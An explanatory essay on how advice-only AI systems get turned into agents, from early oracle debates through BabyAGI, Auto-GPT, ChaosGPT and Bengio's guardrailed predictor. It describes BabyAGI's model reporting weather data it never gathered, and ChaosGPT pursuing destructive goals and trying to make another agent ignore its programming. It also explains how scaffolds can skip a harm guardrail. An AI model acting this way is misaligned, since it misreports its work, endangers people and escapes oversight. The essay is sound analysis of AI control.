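# Chat assistants that write code for autonomous agents, and what they show about keeping AI to advice only

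## What does it mean to turn an advice-only AI into an agent?

An advice-only AI gives people information and leaves every action to them. People who study the risks of very capable AI have long discussed this as a safety measure. They reason that a system that can only answer questions cannot itself move money, send emails or operate machines. A standard objection is that someone can easily undo the restriction by asking the system how to build a program that does act, then building it. Since 2023, something similar has been happening as chat models that could only reply in text have become widely available and users have asked them for the code of programs that trade, browse the web or do office work without a person approving each step. Some writers on AI safety take this as evidence for the objection.

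An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions and takes no other action in the world. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the debate about such systems took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The *advice-only boundary* is the rule that an AI may inform people but only people may act. *Conversion* means making a system that acts on its own from an AI that only gives answers.

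### Tools and agents

The sense of *tool* used here comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity devoted to AI risk for assuming that any advanced AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores many routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

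Karnofsky then described the two kinds of program as short lists of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, showing what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent executes A. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software keeps the calculation separate from what follows, so programmers can choose to write the display step and leave out the execution step. He thought future AI would probably have the same structure, though he said he was not highly confident.

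In his account, the tool is safe because execution is a separable last step. Someone other than the original programmer could therefore add that step and turn the tool into an agent. He did not regard every move in that direction as a mistake. He wrote that a tool could help people test the goals they meant eventually to give an agent, and that people could let a tool gather its own data with less and less review once the review steps had proved reliable.

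Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about were agents in a box, systems with their own goals that people hoped to contain by force, whereas a tool has no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known writer, had argued that an AI couldn't answer questions without having goals, because it needs them to decide how to think. That dispute is about what happens inside the AI. An advice-only AI can be turned into an agent whether or not it has goals, because this takes only good answers and a person who uses them.

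### The conversion claim and its versions

This claim already appears in an email exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky sketched an oracle, a program that predicts the result of each possible action and reports the best one to its user. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, answered that such a system is inherently unstable, because somebody need only connect it to "a trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. Together the two programs form an agent, although the oracle itself still only gives advice. In Tallinn's example, the master program repeatedly queries the oracle about which packets of data to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

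Karnofsky conceded part of this. When Tallinn asked whether adding the main loop would be "rather trivial", he replied "probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send data might accomplish less than an able-bodied human with money. He was less willing to concede that anyone would want to do it. Google Maps does not drive a car unless the owner connects the car to it, he wrote, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person." He thought even a greedy owner of a very powerful tool would ask it for weapons designs and keep control of what happened next, and that letting the system rewrite itself and take its own actions would be the last thing such an owner wanted.

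In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, argues that the push to turn a tool into an agent could come from the tool's advice rather than from the user. He imagines someone asking a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal, using only the resources that person controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself, so a plan that leaves it idle wastes the most valuable thing the person owns. So for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the tool, the better that plan becomes. The plan need not be explicit about this. It might copy the software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

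Readers objected beneath the post that a tool told to do some task and then stop has no reason to create anything that carries on. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the contents of the plan. A more damaging objection was that the argument concerns a system nobody had specified. Those defending the argument conceded a good deal here, saying that one can set up a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent, but that how far the toy case generalises is "the real question". The record since 2023 offers only indirect evidence on this version of the argument, because in most cases a person decided to have an agent and asked for it. Another reader raised a problem closer to what people actually do, asking how to stop humans from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

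Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* describes conversion partly as an opportunity, since people who want a safe agent could build an oracle first and ask it how to design one. Byrnes also defended the advice-only boundary as a rule for society. He argued that outside auditors have at least a chance of verifying that an AI only puts pixels on a screen, while a rule that permits agents of sufficiently low impact invites endless dispute about what is sufficient. He thought the boundary also gives some protection, because a rogue employee could remove the restraints from a working agent with a small edit but would have to do more to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent. He could not say how much more, only that it was "probably not that high a barrier, but higher than the alternatives", and that it depended on how people build the oracle and who has access to it.

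The post leaves one tension unresolved. An oracle that can explain how to design a safe agent could presumably explain how to design unsafe ones too, and preventing people from asking it that would depend mostly on access control. The post states its position clearly, but Byrnes assumed an oracle that gives honest answers, marked the post as low confidence, and added a note in 2022 that it contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

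One reply to him pointed to high-frequency trading, where taking the human out is an advantage because it shortens reaction time. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, builds a general argument on such cases. Part of the argument applies Amdahl's law, a rule in computing. If a human overseer accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If *h* is one half, the process can at most double in speed. Making the machine's half ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of about 1.8, and the human then accounts for some 91% of the remaining time. Each further improvement in the machine raises that share. The human can also come to account for more of the errors. Gwern writes that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, the human partner contributed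 a good deal at first, but from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even ones as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

Behind the arithmetic is the idea that customers want results, and want advice only as a means to them. On this view, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but the pressure to make it will remain. Karnofsky had responded to an earlier form of the argument, in which rival teams race for power by building agents. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures to stop people from launching them. Both positions accept that some people will want to build agents, but they differ over whether anything can stop them.

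The essay's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always decline to act, so given enough experience to learn when acting is useless, it should do at least as well as a tool. This supports the prediction that people will prefer agents, but it gives less support to the idea that they can get good ones by asking a tool, since the agents Gwern mostly has in mind learn by acting, through trial, error and reward. That idea gets some support from a later remark in the essay that Gwern had thought the danger of a tool containing agent-like planning mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

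Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats conversion as a general property of very capable systems. Its tenth chapter sorts them into types, including the oracle, the "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own to pursue long-range aims. In *Superintelligence 15*, reading-group notes on the book, Katja Grace summarises the chapter as holding that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do. She adds that people can use each type to make the others. The chapter also notes that anyone planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions, and that people may misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. Because these claims are about superintelligent systems, we can infer little from them about how much work it would take an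 ordinary user to turn a much weaker oracle into an agent.

*Thinking inside the box*, the main paper on oracles, by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, focuses on how to control them. It defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. According to LessWrong, its topics include physical confinement, manipulation of the people around the oracle, and which questions are safe to ask. A user deliberately turning an oracle into an agent fits best under the last topic, because a careful overseer might refuse to pass on a request like "Write me an agent."

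### Why chat assistants serve as a test

A *chat assistant* is a language model that a company offers as a conversation partner. A language model is a system that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. OpenAI released the best-known chat assistant, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Early chat assistants returned only text. If the text was a computer program, the user had to copy it, run it, report any errors back to the assistant, and supply whatever passwords or money the program needed. The release of these assistants gave an advice-only system to millions of people who had not been selected for caution and let them decide what to ask for, although nobody had set this up as an experiment in AI safety.

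The assistants were imperfect oracles, which affects what anyone can infer from them. Their developers had trained them to be helpful, using human judgements of which replies were better, so they usually wrote code when asked politely. An oracle whose operators took the boundary between advice and action seriously might well refuse. The companies also sold access through an *API*, an interface that lets a program, rather than a person typing, send questions to a model or orders to a service. OpenAI opened one for the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. With an API, a user's own program can put a question to the model, carry out the reply and ask again, which is all that Tallinn's master program has to do. Within weeks, hobby projects such as BabyAGI and Auto-GPT were doing this. Byrnes had pictured an oracle that probably had no internet connection. The commercial assistants therefore test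 the boundary close to its weakest, since there were few controls on who could ask and the API already let users' programs act on the replies.

### Willingness and sufficiency

Karnofsky's phrase about the car, "neither easy nor tempting", denies two things, and the evidence is easier to read if we separate them. *Willingness* is whether people who have an advice-only AI will try to turn it into an agent. *Sufficiency* is whether the AI's answers are enough to produce a capable agent. Gwern's argument from competition is mainly about willingness. Bostrom's remark that the types can emulate one another is about sufficiency, as is most of what Tallinn said about the master program.

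Willingness to build an agent doesn't imply that a model's answers are sufficient to build one, or vice versa. Someone who spends a weekend on an agent that fails at every task has shown only willingness. A laboratory might show that a model's answers suffice for a strong agent while the public has no interest in having one. Even a working agent is weaker evidence of sufficiency than it first appears, because its maker may already have known how to program it. The relevant measure is then *uplift*, how much more people achieve with an AI's help than with the other means available to them.

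Sufficiency also depends on the kind of agent produced. A *scaffold* is the ordinary code around a model that stores memory, carries out the model's outputs and prompts it for the next step. A *wrapper agent* has a scaffold that calls a language model at every step, so the model remains the source of its decisions, and whoever controls access to the model can shut the agent down. A *stand-alone agent* is designed with a model's help but runs without calling any language model, so closing the API would not stop it. An oracle with no API could therefore still yield an agent, but all the competence that agent needed would have to fit into the code the oracle wrote, unless the user found a way to automate the chat window.

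## How does a short program make a question-answering model act?

A wrapper agent's scaffold runs a short loop in which it questions the model, acts on the reply, and adds the result to the next question. The model takes in text and returns text, as it does in a chat window.

### The loop

Two lines describe the cycle:

*a*ₜ = parse(*M*(*g*, *h*ₜ))

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

Here *t* counts the rounds from 0, and *g* is the goal, which the user writes once in ordinary language. The history *h*ₜ lists all the program's actions and observations before round *t*, so it starts empty. The program sends the goal and the history to the model *M*, which returns the text *M*(*g*, *h*ₜ). "Parse" is ordinary code that searches this text for an action *a*ₜ in a form the program can carry out. Carrying it out produces an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, such as the contents of a web page or an error message.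 The plus sign means that the program appends the action and the observation to the history.

Suppose the goal is a weather report, and the program sends the model this goal with a list of permitted commands. The model might reply "SEARCH: San Francisco weather today". The parsing code recognises the first word, and the program passes the rest to a search engine, which returns the text *o*₁. In the next round, the program sends the model the goal again, along with the search and its results.

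The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send the history with every question. An agent can stay with a task and build on earlier steps because that history is stored as text on the user's side. People did the program's job by hand in early 2023 when they pasted error messages back into ChatGPT.

Automating this took no advance in the models. BabyAGI and Auto-GPT called existing models in an endless loop, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a 2023 overview. By default, Auto-GPT waited for the user to approve each step. It also had "continuous modes" that skipped approval, which the overview warned were very likely to go wrong. Only a pause for a keystroke limits such a program to advice, and the user can switch that pause off.

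### BabyAGI's code

BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published in spring 2023, is short enough to show almost whole. Nakajima (2023), in *babyagi*, the notes that accompany the code, puts it at 140 lines, of which 105 are instructions and the rest comments and blanks. The program keeps a to-do list and uses the model for three jobs: executing a task, creating new tasks and ranking the list. In outline:

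```
tasks = ["Make a to-do list"];  memory = empty
repeat:
    task   = take the first item from tasks
    past   = look up related finished tasks in memory
    result = model(EXECUTE, goal, past, task)
    save task and result in memory
    new    = model(CREATE, goal, task, result, tasks)
    tasks  = model(RANK, goal, tasks + new)
    stop if the number of rounds has reached the user's limit
```

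The words in capitals stand for prompts of a few sentences each. LangChain, a software library for linking prompts together, has its own version of the program, and its *BabyAGI User Guide* prints the prompts in full. The execution prompt begins "You are an AI who performs one task based on the following objective", and the program then fills in the objective, the finished tasks and the task at hand. The creation prompt contains the latest result, the unfinished tasks and an instruction to create new tasks that do not overlap with the unfinished ones. The ranking prompt is an instruction to return the whole list, numbered, in a sensible order, with nothing removed. After ranking, the program parses the reply crudely, splitting it at line breaks and treating whatever comes before the first full stop in a line as the task's number, so a line without a full stop drops off the list.

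LangChain's guide includes a run with the goal "Write a weather report for SF today". In the first round, the only task is to make a to-do list. The model replies to the execution prompt with four steps: check the day's temperature range, gather temperature data, analyse it and write the report, and publish the report. The program saves this reply, sends it back with the creation prompt, and then has the model rank the resulting tasks. The list now holds five tasks, starting with gathering data on the expected temperature range and ending with publishing the report.

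In the second round, the program sends the model the first task on the list. The model replies that it has gathered the data and that temperatures will range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps that create and rank tasks then lengthen the list to nine, including a comparison with historical averages that the user had not asked for.

The program had no function for fetching weather data, so the model gathered none and wrote what a successful report of the task would look like. The guide describes BabyAGI as able to generate and "pretend to execute" tasks. In the third and last round, the model gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees, which contradicts its previous answer. This may have happened because the model was not shown the earlier figures. When the code looks up finished tasks for the execution prompt, it retrieves their titles but not their results.

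Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima's original did not carry out its responses either. Other developers soon published versions that did. The original had the formula's goal, history and loop, but every observation was more of the model's own text, so it planned like an agent but had no effect on anything outside itself.

In a second example, from LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the programmer replaced the execution step with one that could call a search engine. This connected the model to the outside world, but its decisions were no better than before. The results began to include usable forecasts, such as temperatures of 63, 65, 71, 73 and 66 degrees for the coming days. But the program soon strayed from its goal, which was a short weather report. It looked up average wind speeds for the past month twice, with answers of 3.2 and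 2.7 metres per second. At one point the model referred to a graph "created", although the program had no way to draw one.

The model's output determines which tasks to add, which comes first and what a finished task looks like. The program handles memory, repetition and parsing, and provides the functions that reach the outside world. The agent can take only the actions that someone has written a function for. The user provides the goal and, for BabyAGI, two API keys, which are secret codes that identify a paying customer. One key is for OpenAI and the other is for Pinecone, the company whose database stored the results.

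The user also pays for every call to the model. Nakajima warns in his notes that running the script continuously can lead to high usage, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk. An agent that trades shares or sends email needs more passwords and perhaps a funded account. The user has to provide these only once, and the program can then use them any number of times.

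### Bengio on the same step

BabyAGI turned a commercial chat model into an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has described the same conversion for systems that he hopes will be safer and much more capable. His view of this conversion has changed since 2023.

That year Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, proposed two neural networks. The first would have no goals and would produce theories that explain data. The second would learn from the first how to answer questions, by estimating the probability of an answer given the question and the data. Bengio wrote that people could use this second network as an oracle, or as an agent if the question contains "not only a goal but also sensory measurements" that should guide the next action. Its use as an agent is the first line of the formula, where *g* is the goal and *h*ₜ includes the measurements. Bengio regarded the first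 network as the safest kind of AI, partly because it cannot directly answer a question about how to achieve something.

By 2025 the idea had become a research plan called Scientist AI. The system would return probabilities and keep no memory between queries, so the same question would always get the same answer. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent, and said they aimed to avoid this. They also expected that some users might do it, deliberately or not, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having outside code execute the answers. Removing the model's memory doesn't prevent this, because the outside code can store the history. They proposed that the system also estimate whether a question or answer posed an unacceptable risk, and withhold the answer if it did.

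In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio presented conversion as part of the plan. He said that the world is demanding agents and that an honest predictor can be made into one while keeping its safety guarantees. The method starts by asking the predictor for the probability that a given action will achieve the user's goal, and also a safety goal, in the present circumstances. If *Q* is the predictor, a simple rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest *Q*(goal achieved | *h*ₜ, *a*) among those for which *Q*(serious harm | *h*ₜ, *a*) stays below a set threshold. The model only returns probabilities, and a separate program lists the possible actions, compares their probabilities and chooses one, much as in the oracle that Karnofsky sketched for Tallinn.

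Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that critics had once objected to the plan because an oracle was too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that he was proposing something of the kind. He said that if the part that chooses actions were trained separately from the guardrail, the part that estimates harm, a clever chooser could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. He hoped to prevent this by training both as one network and keeping the chooser out of areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

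The published mathematics does not establish the claim about agents that Bengio made in the interview. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the predictor alone. It leaves out of scope the safety of agents built on top of the predictor and deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. The result is that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors to be found, before training, among those that fit the training objective about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper acknowledges that the proof takes a few lines once one assumes that *C* has a limit, so the reassurance depends on less formal arguments that both numbers are small.

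In a written summary of the interview, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. They also worry that it could arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio himself said that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself".

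This last point matters most for conversion, because the guardrail works only if the surrounding program uses it. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) describes a version of the design in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. A separate layer then compares the action's predicted consequences with safety thresholds before allowing it. An organisation that runs both the predictor and this layer can enforce the check, but a user with direct access to the predictor can write a scaffold that never queries it about harm, unless the predictor's operator also screens the questions and answers.

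### How errors add up

An agent usually has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.95, an agent completes a twenty-step task 36% of the time, and at *p* = 0.99 it does so 82% of the time. Over a hundred steps, the figures fall to 0.6% and 37%. Someone asking single questions in a chat window might barely notice the difference between 95% and 99% accuracy, but for an agent it can determine whether long tasks are worth attempting.

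The calculation assumes that any failed step ruins the task. The loop offers a way around this, because the result of each action goes back to the model, which may see that something went wrong and try again. Suppose the agent notices a failed step with probability *d* and retries as often as needed, with the same chance of success each time. The chance that the step eventually comes out right is then

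*p* + (1 − *p*)*d* × *p* + ((1 − *p*)*d*)² × *p* + … = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*).

For a task of twenty steps this gives:

| Failed steps that the agent notices | Success at *p* = 0.95 | Success at *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36% | 82% |
| half | 59% | 90% |
| four in five | 81% | 96% |
| nine in ten | 90% | 98% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and catches 90% of its errors does better than one that gets 99% right and never checks. An agent's ability to notice its errors can therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

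Real tasks can be easier or harder than the ones in this model. Some steps matter little, and an agent can still succeed after a useless web search without repairing anything. But while a program can rerun a script that crashed, it cannot take back a payment or an email. Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt, since the same language model is working from nearly the same history. Some errors produce no error message at all. In the LangChain run, the model reported weather data that it had not gathered, and the program recorded the reply as a completed task.

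Programming is a favourable case because faulty code often produces an error when it runs. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (2024), Andrew Ng compared published results on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, solved 48.1% of the problems when it wrote each answer in one go, and its successor GPT-4 solved 67.0%. GPT-3.5 inside an agent loop solved up to 95.1%, a larger improvement than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

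If the retry formula applied, GPT-3.5 would have had to catch about 95% of its failed attempts to improve that much. The comparison is rough because a second attempt at a hard problem is likely to fail too. "Up to" also means that 95.1% was the best result among several research teams' methods. These models are now obsolete, and results on short problems with a clear right answer are weak evidence about open-ended work. The scores do show that, even then, a program could get much better results from a model than its one-shot answers suggested.

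### Agents that call a model and agents that do not

In everything described so far the program goes back to the model at every step. A stand-alone agent needs the model only while someone is writing the code. A very simple one trades a share whenever its price crosses a threshold:

```
every minute:
    price = get_price("ACME")
    if price < 90 and shares == 0:  buy(10)
    if price > 110 and shares > 0:  sell(10)
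```

A chat assistant can write this program in a single reply. The user adds the password for a brokerage account and starts the program, which then buys and sells without anyone approving the orders. It barely qualifies as an agent, since it chooses by comparing two numbers, but it does observe, act and observe again. In the formula, a fixed rule replaces *M*.

A wrapper agent for the same job would replace the two comparisons with a call to a model. Every minute, it would send the model the goal, recent prices and current holdings, then look for BUY, SELL or WAIT in the reply. The model could take account of a change in the user's instructions, or of a news story about the company if the program included one. But the owner would pay for each decision, the program would have to wait for each reply, and the model might decide differently when given the same facts twice. The stand-alone program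 costs almost nothing to run and reacts at once, and its owner can test the exact rule on past prices before risking any money. But if the company splits its shares and the price halves overnight, the program will buy as if the shares had lost half their value.

A wrapper's code contains very little of the agent's skill, while a stand-alone agent's code has to contain all of it. BabyAGI's 105 lines contain no information about the weather or anything else a user might ask for, and a competent programmer could write them without help. The skill comes from the model's answers while the agent runs, so a better model makes a better agent with the same code. Researchers have since had models search for better scaffolds, which can also improve the agent.

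This difference matters when programs can't call the model, for instance because its operator offers no API and lets only approved people type questions. A person then has to carry messages between the wrapper and the model. BabyAGI calls the model three times a round, so twenty rounds would mean copying sixty prompts and sixty replies by hand. The agent would run only as fast as the person could copy them, and the operator would have sixty chances to notice what was going on. The price-threshold program needs one exchange with the model, after which the operator is no longer involved.

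Withdrawing access is a less certain remedy once people can run capable models at home. Nakajima's notes explain how to use BabyAGI with Llama, a Meta model that people can run on their own computers. No company can switch off a wrapper agent set up this way, although its decisions are only as good as the model's. An operator who keeps a much stronger model behind a chat window can still cut off wrappers' access to it. If the operator runs a guardrail like Bengio's, it could also check a wrapper's actions one at a time. For a stand-alone agent, the guardrail would have to assess the code before releasing it, without knowing which accounts the user will connect the agent to or how long the agent will run.

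## What happened in spring 2023, and who wrote the code?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day a designer promised to carry out whatever business advice it gave him. By early April two programs, BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, were acting on a language model's output without needing a person to carry it out. Commentary on AI safety soon included an inaccurate account of these events, in which an investor who could not program had GPT-4 build him an agent. That account confuses the two programs and understates what the investor already knew.

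### A person carries out the advice

The designer was Jackson Greathouse Fall. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) prints his prompt in full. The prompt began "You are HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" and set the goal of turning $100 into as much money as possible, legally and in the shortest possible time. Fall described himself as the model's liaison with the physical world and promised "I will do everything you say", though he ruled out manual labour. He posted the results on Twitter.

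GPT-4 proposed a website that would earn commissions on eco-friendly products, and Fall bought the domain it had found, greengadgetguru.com, for $8.16. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, the model's replies on the first day also included a site design, a blog post, logo prompts for an image generator, and an instruction to spend $40 on advertising. Later it suggested hiring a writer to produce the articles with ChatGPT and developing subscription software.

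Formally, this was still advice. The model returned text, and Fall could have declined any instruction, but he had promised in advance not to. Armstrong had listed people constantly consulting and obeying a tool as one way it might become an agent, but he expected the tool's own plan to lead them to do so. Fall set up the arrangement himself, one day after the model came out.

The business results are hard to separate from the publicity. Fall reported about $7,800 from investors within four days and $130 in revenue by 22 March. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* (2023) reports that the revenue came without any sales, advertising or affiliate links, so its source is unclear. Fall's Twitter following had meanwhile grown from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000, and according to The Hustle, the investors probably would not have appeared without it. On 12 April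 he announced that he would put his other work ahead of the project. The website then had one article and a lot of placeholder text, and it later went offline.

HustleGPT is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could run a business, but better evidence that people were willing to let it try. Other people took up the "HustleGPT challenge" within days, and by mid-April two online groups devoted to it had about 5,200 and 3,500 members.

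### A program takes over

Yohei Nakajima wanted to try the challenge but decided he was too busy, he recalled in *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. But the people he followed "were just doing what ChatGPT told them to do", so he wondered whether he could take the person out of the process. He gave himself a weekend to prototype an "autonomous startup founder".

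Yohei Nakajima modelled the program's task list on his own working day and supposed that founders work in much the same way. He shared the first version on Twitter on 28 March, according to his notes, *babyagi*. The shorter version followed on 2 April under a name a friend had suggested as a joke.

Fall had carried messages back and forth for GPT-4 and acted in the world on its behalf, for example by buying the domain. Nakajima's loop automated only the messages. When he gave the program the goal of building a mobile health company, it worked through a business model, a fundraising strategy, hiring and competitors, but he says the output "was all language". So for a few days, the version that relied on a person had more effect on the world than the automated one.

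People who saw his video asked whether the program could do anything besides found companies, so he tried other goals. One was to make as many paper clips as possible, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with only that goal uses up the Earth's resources. By Nakajima's account, the program put creating safety protocols at the top of its task list. Yudkowsky shared the result approvingly, and Latent Space describes it as a refusal to turn the world into paper clips. But the program could only write lists, so putting a safety task first is weak evidence of restraint.

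Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, had started earlier. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, traces Auto-GPT to EntrepreneurGPT, a project he announced on 16 March, the day after Fall's prompt. Richards wrote of the model, "I will simply be its body." So Auto-GPT also began with a person carrying out a model's instructions. But Richards was already describing his code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work, as an attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous.

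He released a demonstration on 30 March. The accompanying notes, *Auto-GPT*, describe a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth", which is close to what Fall had asked for. Unlike BabyAGI, it could search the web, save files, run code, send tweets and start further agents for parts of a task. It could do Fall's second job as well as his first, if that job was on a computer. By default, the user still had to approve each step.

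Within a week, someone had also dropped the approval step by running ChaosGPT, a modified copy of Auto-GPT, in continuous mode. The user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists these as destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos and destruction, manipulating people, and becoming immortal.

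ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It used a news article to pick out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to attract Twitter followers interested in such weapons, and its account first posted on 5 April. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then started a second agent, based on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. That agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google. At the time of the article, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

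ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder. If so, much the same model played a destructive role in one conversation and objected in another. The difference most likely came from the scaffold's prompt, since only ChaosGPT was given a written character and goals to follow. A refusal in an ordinary chat was thus a poor guide to how the model would respond inside a program.

The Center for AI Safety judged in *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. It took the episode seriously because, if somebody one day builds an AI capable of severe harm, only one person needs to ask for that harm. Karnofsky had argued that connecting a powerful tool to the world would not tempt "any reasonable person". ChaosGPT ran even though the user behind it may well have been joking.

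| First public | Project | Who or what chose the next step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | HustleGPT | GPT-4 | Fall, by hand |
| 16 March | EntrepreneurGPT | GPT-4 | Richards, by hand |
| 28 March | Nakajima's agent, later BabyAGI | the model, in a loop | nobody, since the output was only text |
| 30 March | Auto-GPT | the model, in a loop | the program, by default after the user's approval |
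| 5 April | ChaosGPT | the model, in a loop | the program, without approval |

### How much of this did GPT-4 write?

HustleGPT involved no agent code. Much of the confusion about who wrote the two programs comes from early commentary. In *On AutoGPT*, an April 2023 issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz corrected his earlier belief that a venture capitalist who did not code had created Auto-GPT over a few days. He wrote that a game designer had created it, and that the venture capitalist had the idea for a similar program, which Mowshowitz calls "BabyGPT", and had GPT-4 write both the code and the accompanying "paper".

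*Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* opens with a note that GPT-4 wrote it "based on the code base". It is laid out like a research article, with an abstract, a method, proposed improvements and a section on worst cases that includes the paper-clip story. Since GPT-4 worked from finished code, the paper describes an existing agent and was not a plan for building it. It also makes the agent sound more capable than it was. It describes the agent as able to "interact with its environment", but Nakajima later said in dbt Labs' *The rapid experimentation of AI agents* that the program made calls to a language model and "was just generating tasks".

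Nakajima's account of how the code was written agrees with Mowshowitz's but is less specific. He told Cognitive Revolution that his first AI projects used no-code tools, which let people assemble software from ready-made parts, and that he moved to real code once he found that ChatGPT could write it. BabyAGI was one of the projects that followed, so a model very likely wrote most of the program. It is unclear from his account how much he specified, tested and corrected, but the idea of a task list with three prompts was his.

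It is uncertain how much work BabyAGI took. VibecodedThis, in *BabyAGI: The Three-Hour Project That Kicked Off the AI Agent Era*, gives about 50 prompts and three hours over two days, but doesn't quote Nakajima for either number. It also wrongly says that he had no coding background. Nakajima spoke of a weekend prototype. He also told dbt Labs that with AI he could produce "some pretty cool code" in two to three hours, but he was talking about his projects in general. His memory for details isn't perfect either. In the podcast he thought he had built the agent before GPT-4 came out, but his own notes date it two weeks after the release, and HustleGPT, which gave him the idea, ran on GPT-4.

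### Was Nakajima a novice?

He told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer, and that he was new to GitHub. That seems to conflict with Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, which calls him a "habitual coder and experimenter".

Both are accurate, because one is about his job and the other about his habits. Nakajima studied economics, finance and leadership, and has never worked as a developer. But his father, an engineer, bought him books, and he began playing with code in high school. He once spent a Christmas break learning Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. At two earlier employers, he wrote spreadsheet scripts that fetched company data and email addresses through APIs. When he started his own fund in 2020, he began programming a customer database in PHP, a language for websites, but decided this was a bad use of an investor's time. By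 his count, BabyAGI was his seventieth AI project.

Someone with that history knows what an API key is, how to run a script, and roughly what a program can do in a loop. A novice would have had to learn these things from the model or someone else, and might not have thought of using a loop. So we can't tell from this case how far someone without that knowledge could have got with GPT-4.

The model mostly saved Nakajima time. He had started with code, found it was not worth his hours and switched to no-code tools, but code became the faster choice again once a model could write it for him. He could probably have written so short a program unaided, but quite possibly would not have bothered. Saving time is a different kind of uplift from giving someone an ability they lack, but it still affects willingness, since a project that takes a weekend will attract people whom a project of several weeks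 would not.

When strangers began to submit improvements to BabyAGI, he found that he didn't understand some of the code. He also says that by the end of the following week, several dozen projects were building on his, run by teams of two or three people who were much better developers than he was. A hobbyist had produced the planning loop with a model's help, and more experienced programmers then gave it the ability to act.

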